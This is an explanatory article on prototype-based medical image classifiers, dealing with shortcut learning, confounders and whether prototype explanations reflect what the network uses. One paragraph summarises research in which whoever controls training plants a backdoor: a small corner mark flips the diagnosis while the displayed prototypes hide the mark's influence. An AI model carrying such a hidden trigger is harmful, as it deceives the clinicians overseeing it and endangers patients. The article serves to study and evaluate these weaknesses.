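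But the same training produced a fracture prototype for casts and splints. The X-rays showing them came from follow-up visits, which Nauta and colleagues had meant to exclude. Like a chest drain, a cast predicts the label well only because doctors apply it after the diagnosis. This prototype also responded to a few images that showed only soft tissue. The network learned to detect casts from the same yes-or-no labels as fibula fractures, so finding a feature without being told to look for it can't by itself show medical knowledge. Displaying the prototypes did expose the problem, and Nauta and colleagues suggest removing the images in which this prototype appears.

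The prototypes with no apparent medical relevance, such as those on soft tissue at the top of the foot, are harder to interpret. They have lower but nonzero weights, so they contribute to some diagnoses. They might represent swelling, which often accompanies a fracture, or the way a technician positions an injured foot, or nothing useful. Nauta and colleagues leave this question for future work.

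The network's accuracy also limits how much medical knowledge we should attribute to it. Its overall accuracy was 77.3%, almost the same for both labels, and it missed about 700 of the 3,033 fracture images in the test set. Some of those images probably don't show the break clearly. Even so, a network can have a prototype that matches Weber B and still miss many fractures.

Prototypes may look medical partly for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. Ankles look much alike from one patient to the next, and Nauta and colleagues found that after the first training stage, which uses no labels, patches of the same prototype already looked alike and generally showed something meaningful. A prototype may therefore always land on the same part of the fibula simply because that part is easy to recognise. The weight the fibula prototype received once training used the labels is better evidence that the network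 learned something about fractures than the prototype's consistent position on the bone.

The trauma surgeon's help makes it less likely that Nauta and colleagues misread the anatomy, but looking at patches can't establish that the fracture itself raises the score. They switched off suspicious prototypes in their networks for skin lesions and hip fractures, but they report no such test of the Weber prototype.

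### How much a sensible look should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence like this. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret medical tests. A positive result is weak evidence of disease if healthy people get one nearly as often as sick people do.

As an invented example, suppose a prototype looks sensible to a clinician with probability 0.9 if the network has real knowledge, meaning that the prototype responds to the diagnostic sign, and with probability 0.6 if the prototype responds to a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio, so someone who began with even odds would end up with odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

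In whole numbers, suppose 100 of 200 prototypes respond to the sign and the other 100 to a shortcut. Then 90 of the first group and 60 of the second will look sensible. A clinician who sees a sensible prototype is looking at one of these 150, and 90 of them (60%) respond to the sign.

The answer depends heavily on how often shortcuts look sensible. The table keeps the other probability at 0.9 and starts from even odds.

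| Probability that a shortcut looks sensible | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real knowledge after a sensible look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

People who find a sensible prototype very convincing are probably assuming something like the top row, in which a shortcut would usually be visible in the prototype. A cast is easy to see, but some shortcuts are not, such as the scanner texture in the invented mammography network. Much of an ankle X-ray is bone and joint, so even a poor prototype has a good chance of showing something a surgeon cares about. No one has measured the true figure for the ankle network, but these are reasons to expect it to be well above 0.1.

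With the original numbers, a prototype that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. Prototypes that respond to the sign look wrong 10% of the time, and those that respond to a shortcut look wrong 40% of the time. A prototype that looks wrong therefore lowers the probability of real knowledge from 50% to 20%, while one that looks right raises it only to 60%. This makes prototypes worth inspecting even if looking right is weak evidence.

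The starting probability also matters. A reader who has just found a cast prototype in the same network might give the next prototype only a 20% chance of responding to a real sign. If that prototype looked clinically sensible, the chance would rise to about 27%.

Several sensible prototypes are better evidence than one, but they add less than independent evidence would. Three independent prototypes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise the probability from 50% to 77%. But prototypes in one network share an encoder and training images. If the encoder mixes scanner texture into its patch vectors, it may do so for all three, and all three will still look sensible.

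The calculation also treats real knowledge and shortcuts as alternatives, although a single prototype can respond partly to a break and partly to something that tends to appear beside it. It concerns only whether the network responds to the sign. The same picture is much weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the network uses the sign as the clinical criterion does. A network that detects fibula fractures but has learned nothing about their severity would produce patches that look almost as good as those of a network that grades them correctly. If the probability of a sensible-looking prototype were 0.9 for the network that grades correctly and 0.85 for the one that only detects fractures, seeing such a prototype would raise the probability of correct grading from 50% to only 51%.

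### The best of 29

All these figures apply only if the clinician judges a prototype picked in advance. If someone looks through the whole set and presents the most convincing one, the evidence is weaker, because a large set will often contain a convincing prototype by chance.

If all 29 prototypes in a network were medically irrelevant, and each had an independent 10% chance of landing on a site that doctors recognise, at least one would land on such a site about 95% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). On average, about three would. Even with only eight prototypes, the number that count towards "fracture" in the ankle network, at least one would do so 57% of the time.

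The Weber prototype was not necessarily a lucky hit. Nauta and colleagues showed patches from all eight fracture prototypes, and the Weber prototype occurred most often, which is a reason to examine it regardless of how it looks. They also report that most of the prototypes' locations are medically relevant. If each prototype had a 10% chance of landing on a recognised site, the probability that at least 15 out of 29 would do so is about one in 50 million.

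But the 10% figure is invented too, and it may be much too low for an ankle X-ray. If an irrelevant prototype had a 60% chance of landing on a site that a surgeon would accept, most of the 29 would do so 86% of the time. The prototypes also aren't really independent, since they come from one network and compete for the same patches.

Researchers could estimate the chance rate by shuffling the labels "fracture" and "no fracture" at random among the training images, training the network again, and asking a surgeon to judge both sets of prototypes without knowing which was which. The shuffled labels would contain no information about fractures. Many of the new prototypes would probably still fall on bones and joints, because shuffling the labels wouldn't affect the first stage of training.

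## Does the network measure the likeness that a clinician sees?

To use a prototype explanation, a clinician compares two image patches by eye, while the network compares two lists of numbers. The clinician can learn why the network gave its answer only if both comparisons pick up the same features. ProtoPNet's training doesn't ensure that they do, so patches as different as a sun and a dog can match the same prototype.

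### Why close vectors can look different

In this invented example, an encoder describes each breast mass with three numbers: how spiky its margin is, how dense it is, and how strongly the image shows the texture of one make of scanner. The prototype is a spiky, dense mass from that make of scanner, with the vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.9). A smooth mass of the same density from the same make has the vector (0.2, 0.8, 0.9), and an equally spiky and dense mass from a different make has (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Their squared distances from the prototype are 0.49 and 0.64. ProtoPNet's formula therefore gives the smooth mass a higher similarity (1.11) than the spiky one (0.94), although a radiologist would judge the spiky one more similar.

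The numbers in a real patch vector have no such labels, and one feature of the image can affect many of them, so nobody can correct the ranking by ignoring a single number.

A network can also classify images correctly when its prototypes don't look like what they match. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) describes training TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet, to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves with only one prototype per group. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. The network classifies a wolf correctly whenever the photograph is closer to the wolf prototype than to the other six.

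### Two experiments on bird photographs

In *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, an early challenge to ProtoPNet, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand the model's explanations only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Using networks trained to recognise 200 species of birds, they showed that a network can score patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

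To show that a high score doesn't guarantee visible likeness, Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They added noise computed to lower the score at the head and raise it at the stomach. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, but still named the species correctly.

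The researchers repeated the procedure on 200 photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five to a different place in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and in 93% with another. Someone has to compute this noise for a particular network, so it won't occur by accident in a hospital. The experiment shows that the network's similarity scores can disagree with how alike things look, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on ordinary images.

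The other experiment is closer to hospital conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. A medical dataset could contain a similar mixture if its images came from several sources. After training three networks on the mixture, the researchers replaced the compressed test photographs with the originals. The birds looked the same, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and another prototype often became the best match. Accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%.

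With compression, these networks were slightly more accurate than similar networks trained on the original photographs, which scored 76–80%. The compression marks probably helped by revealing which half of the species a bird belonged to. Yet the matches for compressed photographs looked sensible, and the explanation gave no indication of the compression.

Requiring the network's similarity scores to match the likeness a clinician sees may be too strict for medicine. A network might usefully give two similar-looking patches different scores because one contains a faint fracture line that most people would overlook. But the clinician couldn't tell from the explanation that the line was the reason for the difference.

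### Pixels outside the box

The displayed patch may also leave out part of what the network used. ProtoPNet's encoder is built from convolutional layers, in which each position typically takes its value from a 3 × 3 square of positions in the previous layer. After two such layers, a position depends on 5 × 5 pixels of the image, and after three, on 7 × 7. This area is called the position's receptive field, and it grows much faster when the encoder also shrinks the grid between some layers, as encoders usually do.

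Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) report in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that most encoders used in earlier studies of such networks have an average receptive field that covers the whole image, and that the lowest average is about 70% of the image. Yet the usual display draws a box around the top 5% of the heatmap.

That display is also accurate only if each cell in the grid describes the part of the image at the same position, which training doesn't guarantee. If an encoder swapped the grid's rows and columns, many of the boxes would be in the wrong place, but ProtoPNet would classify just as well because it takes the best match from anywhere in the grid.

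Carmichael and colleagues tested the heatmaps by starting with random noise and restoring the real photograph's pixels, highest heatmap values first, until the prototype's similarity score recovered. If a heatmap picks out the right pixels, the score should recover after only a few are restored. In a network with receptive fields averaging 9.7% of the image, recovery took 84% of the pixels with the usual heatmap and 13% with a heatmap based on the exact receptive fields.

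Still, a receptive field only shows which pixels could affect a score, and distant ones may contribute very little. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the pixels outside the box can change the score. For each bird photograph in a test set, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew the box around its match. They then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower that score as much as possible.

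In ProtoPNet, the score fell by an average of 24%, whereas it would have stayed the same if it depended only on the contents of the box. About 13 more prototypes from other species then had higher scores, and the network's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Sacha and colleagues also tried two remedies. One adds an alignment loss to the training. The network processes each training image a second time with everything outside the matched region blanked out, and the loss penalises any change in the prototype's similarity map. The other covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns to work without distant context. The table shows the results before training with these remedies and for the best version afterwards. "Box shift" is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

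| Network | Score drop, before | Score drop, after | Box shift, before | Box shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool shares them between classes. The remedies worked very well for ProtoPNet, without lowering its accuracy on unaltered photographs, but barely helped ProtoPool. TesNet did well even without them, which Sacha and colleagues attribute mainly to its different similarity formula.

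As a remedy, Carmichael and colleagues propose PixPNet, a network that takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller, and displays exactly the area that each vector depends on. It identified 75.3% of the birds correctly with fields averaging 9.7% of the image, and 79.8% with fields averaging 52.5%. The second figure is close to the 80.2% their paper lists for ProtoPNet.

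They note that the right field size depends on the application. A small field might suit a fracture line, but radiologists judge some signs, such as a difference in density between the two breasts, over a much larger area.

Confining a similarity score to a box doesn't ensure that it reflects the feature a clinician sees there. JPEG artifacts and scanner texture cover the whole image, so every box contains them, even an accurately drawn one.

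### Birds matched to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that a network's accuracy may depend little on sensible prototype pictures. They began with ProtoViT, a bird classifier that takes its prototypes from training images, as ProtoPNet does, but uses a transformer, a different kind of encoder. They replaced the bird prototypes with close matches from photographs of cars and readjusted the network's final weights. The best of three versions still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, down from 87.2%. The smallest version dropped from 84.5% to 77.8%.

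The explanations now made no sense. One network recognised the least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by matching its eye to a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

Baniecki and Biecek deliberately searched for car patches that were close to the original prototypes in latent space. The encoder had learned from birds, and without their intervention all the prototypes would have come from bird photographs, so the result doesn't mean that a normally trained network confuses birds with cars. But if a network can be this accurate with absurd prototypes, its accuracy is not evidence that sensible-looking prototypes mean what they seem to mean.

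The car prototypes also suggest that some of the scores measure colour. Blue birds matched blue cars, and black wings matched black car doors. If a prototype in an ordinary bird network responded only to blue, its explanations would show one patch of blue feathers next to another, and a viewer would probably think the network recognised a kind of plumage. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations, including their own, are only a biased approximation of what the network has learned.

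Medical networks have the same problem, since even a poor match will tend to look medical, as with the ankle X-rays.

Baniecki and Biecek also worked with PIP-Net, on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. They showed that someone who controls the training can make the network change its diagnosis when a small mark appears in the corner of an image, while the displayed prototypes hide the mark's influence. This is a security risk, but it has little bearing on networks that nobody has tampered with.

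They also could not reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to abstain on unfamiliar images, a result that matters more for ordinary use. Their medical networks classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

### Do people see the likeness?

Davoodi and colleagues asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether the image regions that prototype networks match look similar. They trained six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Each task showed two pairs of images, each with an important prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph. Participants chose the pair with the more similar regions, or answered that both pairs or neither had similar regions. They had to pass a qualifying test first, and the tasks included questions with known answers to catch careless responses.

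Participants accepted 43% of TesNet's matches as similar, the highest rate of any network. ProtoPNet came second with 40%, and ProtoPool came last with 32%.

The wording of the task may have lowered these figures, because someone who found both pairs fairly similar might have chosen only the better one. But Davoodi and colleagues used the same answer options in another experiment, in which participants judged whether each prototype on its own showed a relevant part of the animal or car. Participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes in that experiment, so the answer options alone can't explain why participants rejected most of its matches.

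The difference between the two experiments was just as large for ProtoTree. Participants accepted 90% of its prototypes but only 35% of its matches. A clinician who approves a network's stored prototypes has therefore not checked whether new patients' images resemble them.

In a third experiment, participants tried to predict the network's answer from its ten strongest matches, and for ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time. Each match came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could find the answer by seeing which class had the most support, without judging whether any patches looked alike. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they understood the network's reasoning. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the network's answer.

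Kim, Meister and colleagues had earlier studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in HIVE (2022), a framework for testing visual explanations on people. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to its match. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, reports that HIVE found a clear gap between people's ratings and the networks' scores. It reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look dissimilar to a person.

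Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for covering only two networks and one set of images, and for using a fine-grained rating scale that people may interpret differently. They also object to its rectangular boxes, which can include areas that the heatmap doesn't highlight. In their own study, they outlined the highlighted area and used simpler choices, but they too found that people often fail to see the likeness.

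Neither study's percentages apply directly to medicine, because a radiologist would notice differences between two masses that an untrained participant would miss, and would disregard others as irrelevant. Clinicians' ratings of medical prototypes are better evidence of whether the network measures the likeness that a clinician sees.

### Finding out what the score responds to

Researchers can test why two patches match by altering a single property of one of them. If removing the colour from a patch makes its similarity score fall sharply, the prototype responds to colour. They can also test shape by distorting the outline, or texture by smoothing the surface, though it is hard to change one of these properties without affecting the others.

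Some developers have tried to build this separation into the network. Elhadri and colleagues describe one such design, LucidPPN, which shows the user how colour contributes to a match, but not how shape or texture does. This would be a serious limitation for X-rays, which have no colour.

Another approach is to make the score less sensitive to differences that shouldn't matter. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained their networks with every training photograph having a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species. Accuracy was then almost the same on compressed and original photographs, at 75–78%, and the scores were much steadier, though not completely steady. Developers can only use this remedy for differences they already suspect, so it wouldn't help with a difference between hospitals that nobody has noticed.

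Training against computed noise is a more general defence. It reduced the success rate of the head-to-stomach procedure from 99.5% to 34% in one network and from 93% to 27% in the other. But it also reduced their accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%, a loss few hospitals would accept in a diagnostic tool.

The more recent *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares the steadiness of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four sets of photographs. The researchers slightly changed brightness, contrast and colour, and added a little noise, blur and compression, all at once. PIP-Net's scores and match locations were the steadiest, which fits its contrastive training. The order of its top prototypes still fluctuated, probably because their scores were so close.

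ProtoPNet was more sensitive to the changes when it had to distinguish ten kinds of animals than about 200 bird species or car models. The researchers infer that it relies on simpler features when the task is easier. If this also applies to medicine, it could be a problem for networks that choose between only two answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", because a simple feature may be enough to separate them.

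These results are encouraging for PIP-Net, but a score can stay steady without matching a person's judgement. The test used mild changes, similar to those in the networks' training, and the compression was much lighter than in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also applied the changes equally to all classes, so the test could not show whether a network had learned to use compression as a clue to the label. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved.

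### "This mass looks like that mass"

Suppose a network gives a new breast mass a high score for similarity to a malignant prototype, and both patches show a dense mass with a spiculated margin. The score could be high because of the margin, which is a strong sign of cancer, or because of the density, which is a weaker one. It could also be high because the same make of scanner produced both images. The clinician could see the same patches, boxes and score in all three cases.

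If the new mass had a smooth margin, the radiologist could see that the patches differ and might question the match. When both margins are spiculated, the radiologist sees no reason to question it, even if the score depends entirely on the scanner. The error might be noticed only when a spiculated mass from a different scanner gets a low score and the network calls it benign.

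## Can a model with sensible prototypes still rely on a confounder?

Comparing breast masses by scanner texture helps a network only if the scanner happens to predict the diagnosis. Medical data contain many such correlations, most of which come from routine care.

### How care leaves traces in an image

A network can predict a diagnosis from visible signs of how or where an X-ray was taken, or of treatment the patient is already receiving. The sickest patients may be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, while the others stand in the radiology department. A cancer centre sees more tumours than a screening clinic and may use a different make of scanner. Patients already under treatment may have a drain, a cast or a screw that shows in the image.

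In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much of this a network can pick up. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, along with five facts about each patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. They trained models to predict each of these facts from the image alone. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

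Predictions of hip fracture from the image had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was about the same, 0.79, for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and it was 1.00 for the scanner model.

Badgeley and colleagues next tested whether the fracture predictions depended on these circumstances. They compared the fracture images with images of unbroken hips from increasingly similar patients. With randomly chosen comparison images, the AUC was 0.77. Matching patients by age and sex barely changed it (0.76). Also matching them by weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, which is about chance. A developer who had checked only age and sex would have missed the problem.

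This was a fairly weak model, with only 572 fracture images to learn from, and the researchers had condensed each small image to ten numbers. They ran the same test on a stronger hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian emergency patients. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept the image at a much higher resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

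When the encoder had been trained only on everyday photographs and not yet on hips, the scanner was already the largest source of variation among the number lists it produced for the X-rays. Two hips from the same scanner therefore tended to start out close together in latent space. PIP-Net's medical networks also began with an encoder trained on photographs, and further training removes such closeness only if doing so helps reduce the loss.

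Networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are an extreme case of confounding. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described a study of them by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee. In one widely used dataset, almost all the positive images came from a single source and the negative ones from other hospitals. A network could do well on it by recognising the source, for example from text markers or patient positioning. When the researchers tested such networks on X-rays from elsewhere, accuracy fell by half. Accuracy fell similarly for networks trained on images from a single region, although many people had assumed that such data would be less prone to confounding.

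A more recent benchmark, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compares ways of preventing shortcuts. In one experiment, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays chosen so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. The AUC was 0.79 on the ordinary test images and 0.46 on a set in which the link between sex and fluid was reversed. Showing the network the rare combinations more often during training raised the AUC on the reversed set to 0.84, and the best methods reached 0.85. These fixes also raised the AUC on the ordinary test images to 0.88.

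The benchmark then varied how strongly each confounder was linked to the diagnosis. For sex, several fixes already helped when 70–85% of the men in the training data had fluid. For an artificial noise pattern added to retinal scans, they made a clear difference only from about 90%. A network may therefore ignore a confounder that is weakly linked to the diagnosis, but how weak the link must be depends on the confounder.

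### Coloured patches on skin lesions

None of these networks used prototypes. In the same paper as the ankle study, Nauta and colleagues tested whether PIP-Net would also learn a shortcut. They trained it on 19,190 photographs of skin lesions from a public collection with a known confounder. Half of the benign images contain coloured oval patches used to calibrate colour, and none of the malignant images do.

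The network classified 94.1% of the test images correctly, but always answering "benign" would have been correct for 88% of them. The network identified 67% of the malignant images. These figures give no sign of the coloured patches.

Nauta and colleagues used other researchers' outlines of the coloured patches to find the prototypes that responded to them. They counted a prototype as related to the patches if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped with one, and 43 prototypes did. They then pasted a coloured patch into malignant images and ran the network on them. The share it classified as malignant fell from 67% to 9.1%, so adding an object with no medical meaning made the network miss most of the cancers it had previously recognised.

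They corrected the network by setting the weights of these prototypes to zero, without retraining it. The table shows the percentage of each kind of image the network classified correctly before and after the correction.

| Test images | Original network | Patch prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, coloured patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with coloured patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
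| Benign, without coloured patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Before the correction, pasting a coloured patch into malignant images lowered the share classified as malignant by 57.9 percentage points. After the correction, the drop was 3.6 points. The remaining effect might come from prototypes that fell just short of the 20% standard. The correction also made the network slightly more likely to classify images in general as malignant, as expected after removing many prototypes that counted towards "benign".

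In the paper, switching off the 43 prototypes reduced the number in use by only 38, from 113 to 75. Perhaps five of the 43 already had no weight.

The original network also had prototypes that responded to the lesions. Without them, it could not have recognised two thirds of the malignant images, or classified nearly all the benign ones correctly after the correction. They did not prevent errors caused by the patch because PIP-Net adds up points from every matching prototype. Suppose a malignant lesion adds 5 points for "malignant" and 2 for "benign" (these numbers are invented). If a pasted coloured patch matches ten more prototypes, each adding half a point for "benign", the network predicts "benign" by 7 points to 5. The lesion prototypes still match, and may be entirely sensible, but the patch changes the prediction.

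Something like this must have happened often. Benign images with a coloured patch matched an average of 13.6 prototypes before the correction and 2.6 afterwards, so about four fifths of their matches were with prototypes related to the patches. A dermatologist who saw only the other matches would have thought well of the network without properly understanding why it gave its answers.

This experiment is good evidence that prototypes can reveal how much a network relies on a shortcut, and that switching prototypes off can work. It is weaker evidence that prototypes help people discover shortcuts, because the researchers already knew about the coloured patches and had outlines of them. The hip X-rays are a better test of discovery.

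### Hip X-rays of patients who could not move

Nauta and colleagues trained another PIP-Net on 7,548 hip X-rays from the hospital that supplied the ankle data. It classified 94% of the test images correctly. They found that 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one view. Staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, but it isn't part of the standard examination in the outpatient clinic. The edge of the bed is visible in some of the images.

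After Nauta and colleagues switched off all the prototypes tied to this view, the network abstained on about half of the images with that view, giving them a score of zero. They conclude that the network had learned a shortcut and classified some of these images by the type of view alone.

This case is harder to assess than the coloured patches, because immobility is real clinical information. A doctor who sees an elderly patient unable to stand after a fall will suspect a broken hip before looking at an X-ray, usually with good reason. Relying on the view therefore makes some sense, and it probably improved the network's accuracy in that hospital. But immobility does not show the state of the bone, since people may be unable to move for other reasons, such as a stroke, and some people with a broken hip can still walk. A network that relied on the view would tend to overdiagnose fractures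 in the first group and miss them in the second, and these are the patients for whom a doctor most needs to know what the bone looks like.

The doctor also knows that the patient can't move. Suppose this has led the doctor to put the chance of a fracture at 50%, and the network then gives a high fracture score, also because the patient can't move. If the doctor takes the score as new evidence from the bone, the estimate might rise to 80%, although the doctor has learned nothing new. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining their image model's predictions with facts about the patient as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86. The difference is small, but it shows that an image model's answer is more useful when we know what the model used.

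Some of the 20 prototypes may also not have been shortcuts. A broken hip looks different from different angles, so a prototype that responds to the break from one angle would also appear only in that view. In the ankle network, a prototype for a healthy joint responded only to X-rays taken from the front, and Nauta and colleagues considered it reasonable. Switching off real fracture prototypes for the emergency view would also leave the network without evidence, so the zero scores don't distinguish the two explanations. The fracture scores of immobile patients whose hips were not broken would be more informative, because high scores for them too would mean the network was responding to the view.

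The two most important fracture prototypes in the hip network raise a similar question, although both fall on the hip bones. One consistently appears where the head of the thigh bone meets its socket, but the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in its patches might be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and so make a fracture more likely. The other appears at a bony bump near the top of the thigh bone, on the fracture in some images and below it in others.

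If the first prototype does respond to worn bone, it clearly shows that a prototype can look sensible without being a sign of the diagnosis. A worn joint belongs in an X-ray report, and a clinician would probably accept a patch showing one as relevant. But wear suggests an old hip more than a broken one, and many older people have worn hips without a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues removed this sort of information when they matched patients for age and other characteristics.

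### When "abnormal" means metal

For another network, Nauta and colleagues used a public set of X-rays of shoulders, arms, hands and fingers. Each image was labelled "normal" or "abnormal", and "abnormal" could mean a fracture, a joint disease, a lesion, or metal hardware from an operation. Most of the important prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal, such as plates, screws and artificial shoulders.

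The labels define an X-ray with a plate in it as abnormal, so the network classifies it correctly and is not using a shortcut by that definition. The network also helped to find an image mislabelled "normal" that plainly contained metal. But someone who heard that a network detects abnormal bones with 82% accuracy would probably expect it to recognise disease and injury, while most of these prototypes recognise past surgery.

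The overall accuracy doesn't show how well the network would detect a new fracture in an arm that has never had an operation. The network missed 28% of the abnormal test images. If most of those contained no metal, it would be much less useful in an emergency department than its accuracy suggests, but Nauta and colleagues don't report separate results for images with and without metal. The network did learn at least one prototype for joint disease in the fingers, so metal was not the only thing it learned.

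Whether a prototype represents a shortcut can depend on what the label is supposed to mean, which the image patch alone doesn't show. For example, detecting metal plates and screws might be useful if a hospital wants to sort X-rays by whether they need a specialist's attention. But if it wants to find fresh fractures, a plate is a possible confounder, because it mostly shows that a doctor found a fracture earlier.

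The same network also had a prototype for rotated text that counted towards "normal". Rotated text is a confounder however the label is interpreted. In the hip data, a prototype for text in the upper right corner formed during the first training stage but was not relevant to the classification.

### Confounders that no patch shows

These results partly favour prototype networks. As Nauta and colleagues point out, any network trained on the same hip X-rays would probably have learned to use the emergency view, but an ordinary one would not have provided a list of patterns to inspect. People found the view, the rotated text and the ankle casts by looking at patches, and could see from the weights which answer each pattern supported. DeGrave and colleagues needed separate explanation methods to learn that the COVID-19 networks relied on image corners and on letters marking left and right.

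But people could see and name every confounder they found this way, and we can't tell from these how many others they missed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* discusses less visible cues, including patients' race, which networks have predicted from several kinds of medical image even though experts could see no sign of it.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of shortcut in the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and the text of medical reports. They attached 17 small classifiers at different depths of the encoder and measured each one's confidence. In earlier experiments with artificial confounders, noise spread over the whole image had affected the early layers, while a coloured square had affected later ones. With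 real X-rays, patterns that might come from chest drains appeared in the late layers, and patterns that might come from differences between scanners appeared earlier. A clinician could spot a drain in a displayed patch, but not noise that covers the whole image.

Pedersen and colleagues are cautious about the scanner result. Images from one of the scanners also had a letter R in the corner, so the network might have used the letter instead of the noise, and only four of the test images from that scanner showed a collapsed lung. The drain labels were unreliable too. A program had labelled drains in the images without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five that stood out, they found drains in three marked "no drain". Even when developers suspect a particular confounder, they may not have accurate records of which patients it affects.

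People can also miss a confounder if they look at too few images. Janizek said of the COVID-19 networks that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. The ten patches that PIP-Net usually displays for a prototype could all show a fracture even if the prototype also responded to a bed frame in hundreds of weaker matches.

Le and colleagues list preventive measures, including cropping images to the relevant region and using outlines of the disease to keep prototypes away from the background. These would exclude the edge of a bed or a text marker in the corner, but not scanner noise within the lesion.

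### What switching off a prototype leaves behind

Setting a prototype's weight to zero removes its contribution to the diagnosis but doesn't change the encoder or the other prototypes' similarity scores. If the encoder had mixed information about the emergency view into the patch vectors for the bone, a prototype that seemed to show only bone could still respond to that information.

The shortcut benchmark shows that a confounder can remain in latent space after a network's results have improved. The researchers tried to recover the confounder from the part of the latent space that the network used for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but in the original chest X-ray network they could recover the patient's sex with 85% accuracy. Showing the network the rare combinations more often reduced this to 67%, while the best methods reduced it to between 50% and 54%. Yet the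 AUC on the reversed test set was almost as good with the first remedy as with the best methods. For the noise pattern in retinal scans, the confounder could still be recovered with 80% accuracy after the network was shown the rare combinations more often.

However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model may not rely on information about the scanner or hospital, even when that information can be read from its internal numbers. The review describes a microscopy model from which a researcher removed most of the information about each image's hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital dropped from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease dropped only from 0.982 to 0.961. So most of the model's performance on the disease didn't depend on the hospital information.

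There is also evidence that an encoder can support a shortcut and still contain good diagnostic information. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on data in which 75% of patients with the condition had a chest drain, compared with 25% of those without it. They then tested it on patients for whom the link between drains and collapsed lungs was reversed, and its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Without changing the encoder, they adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUC rose to 0.73.

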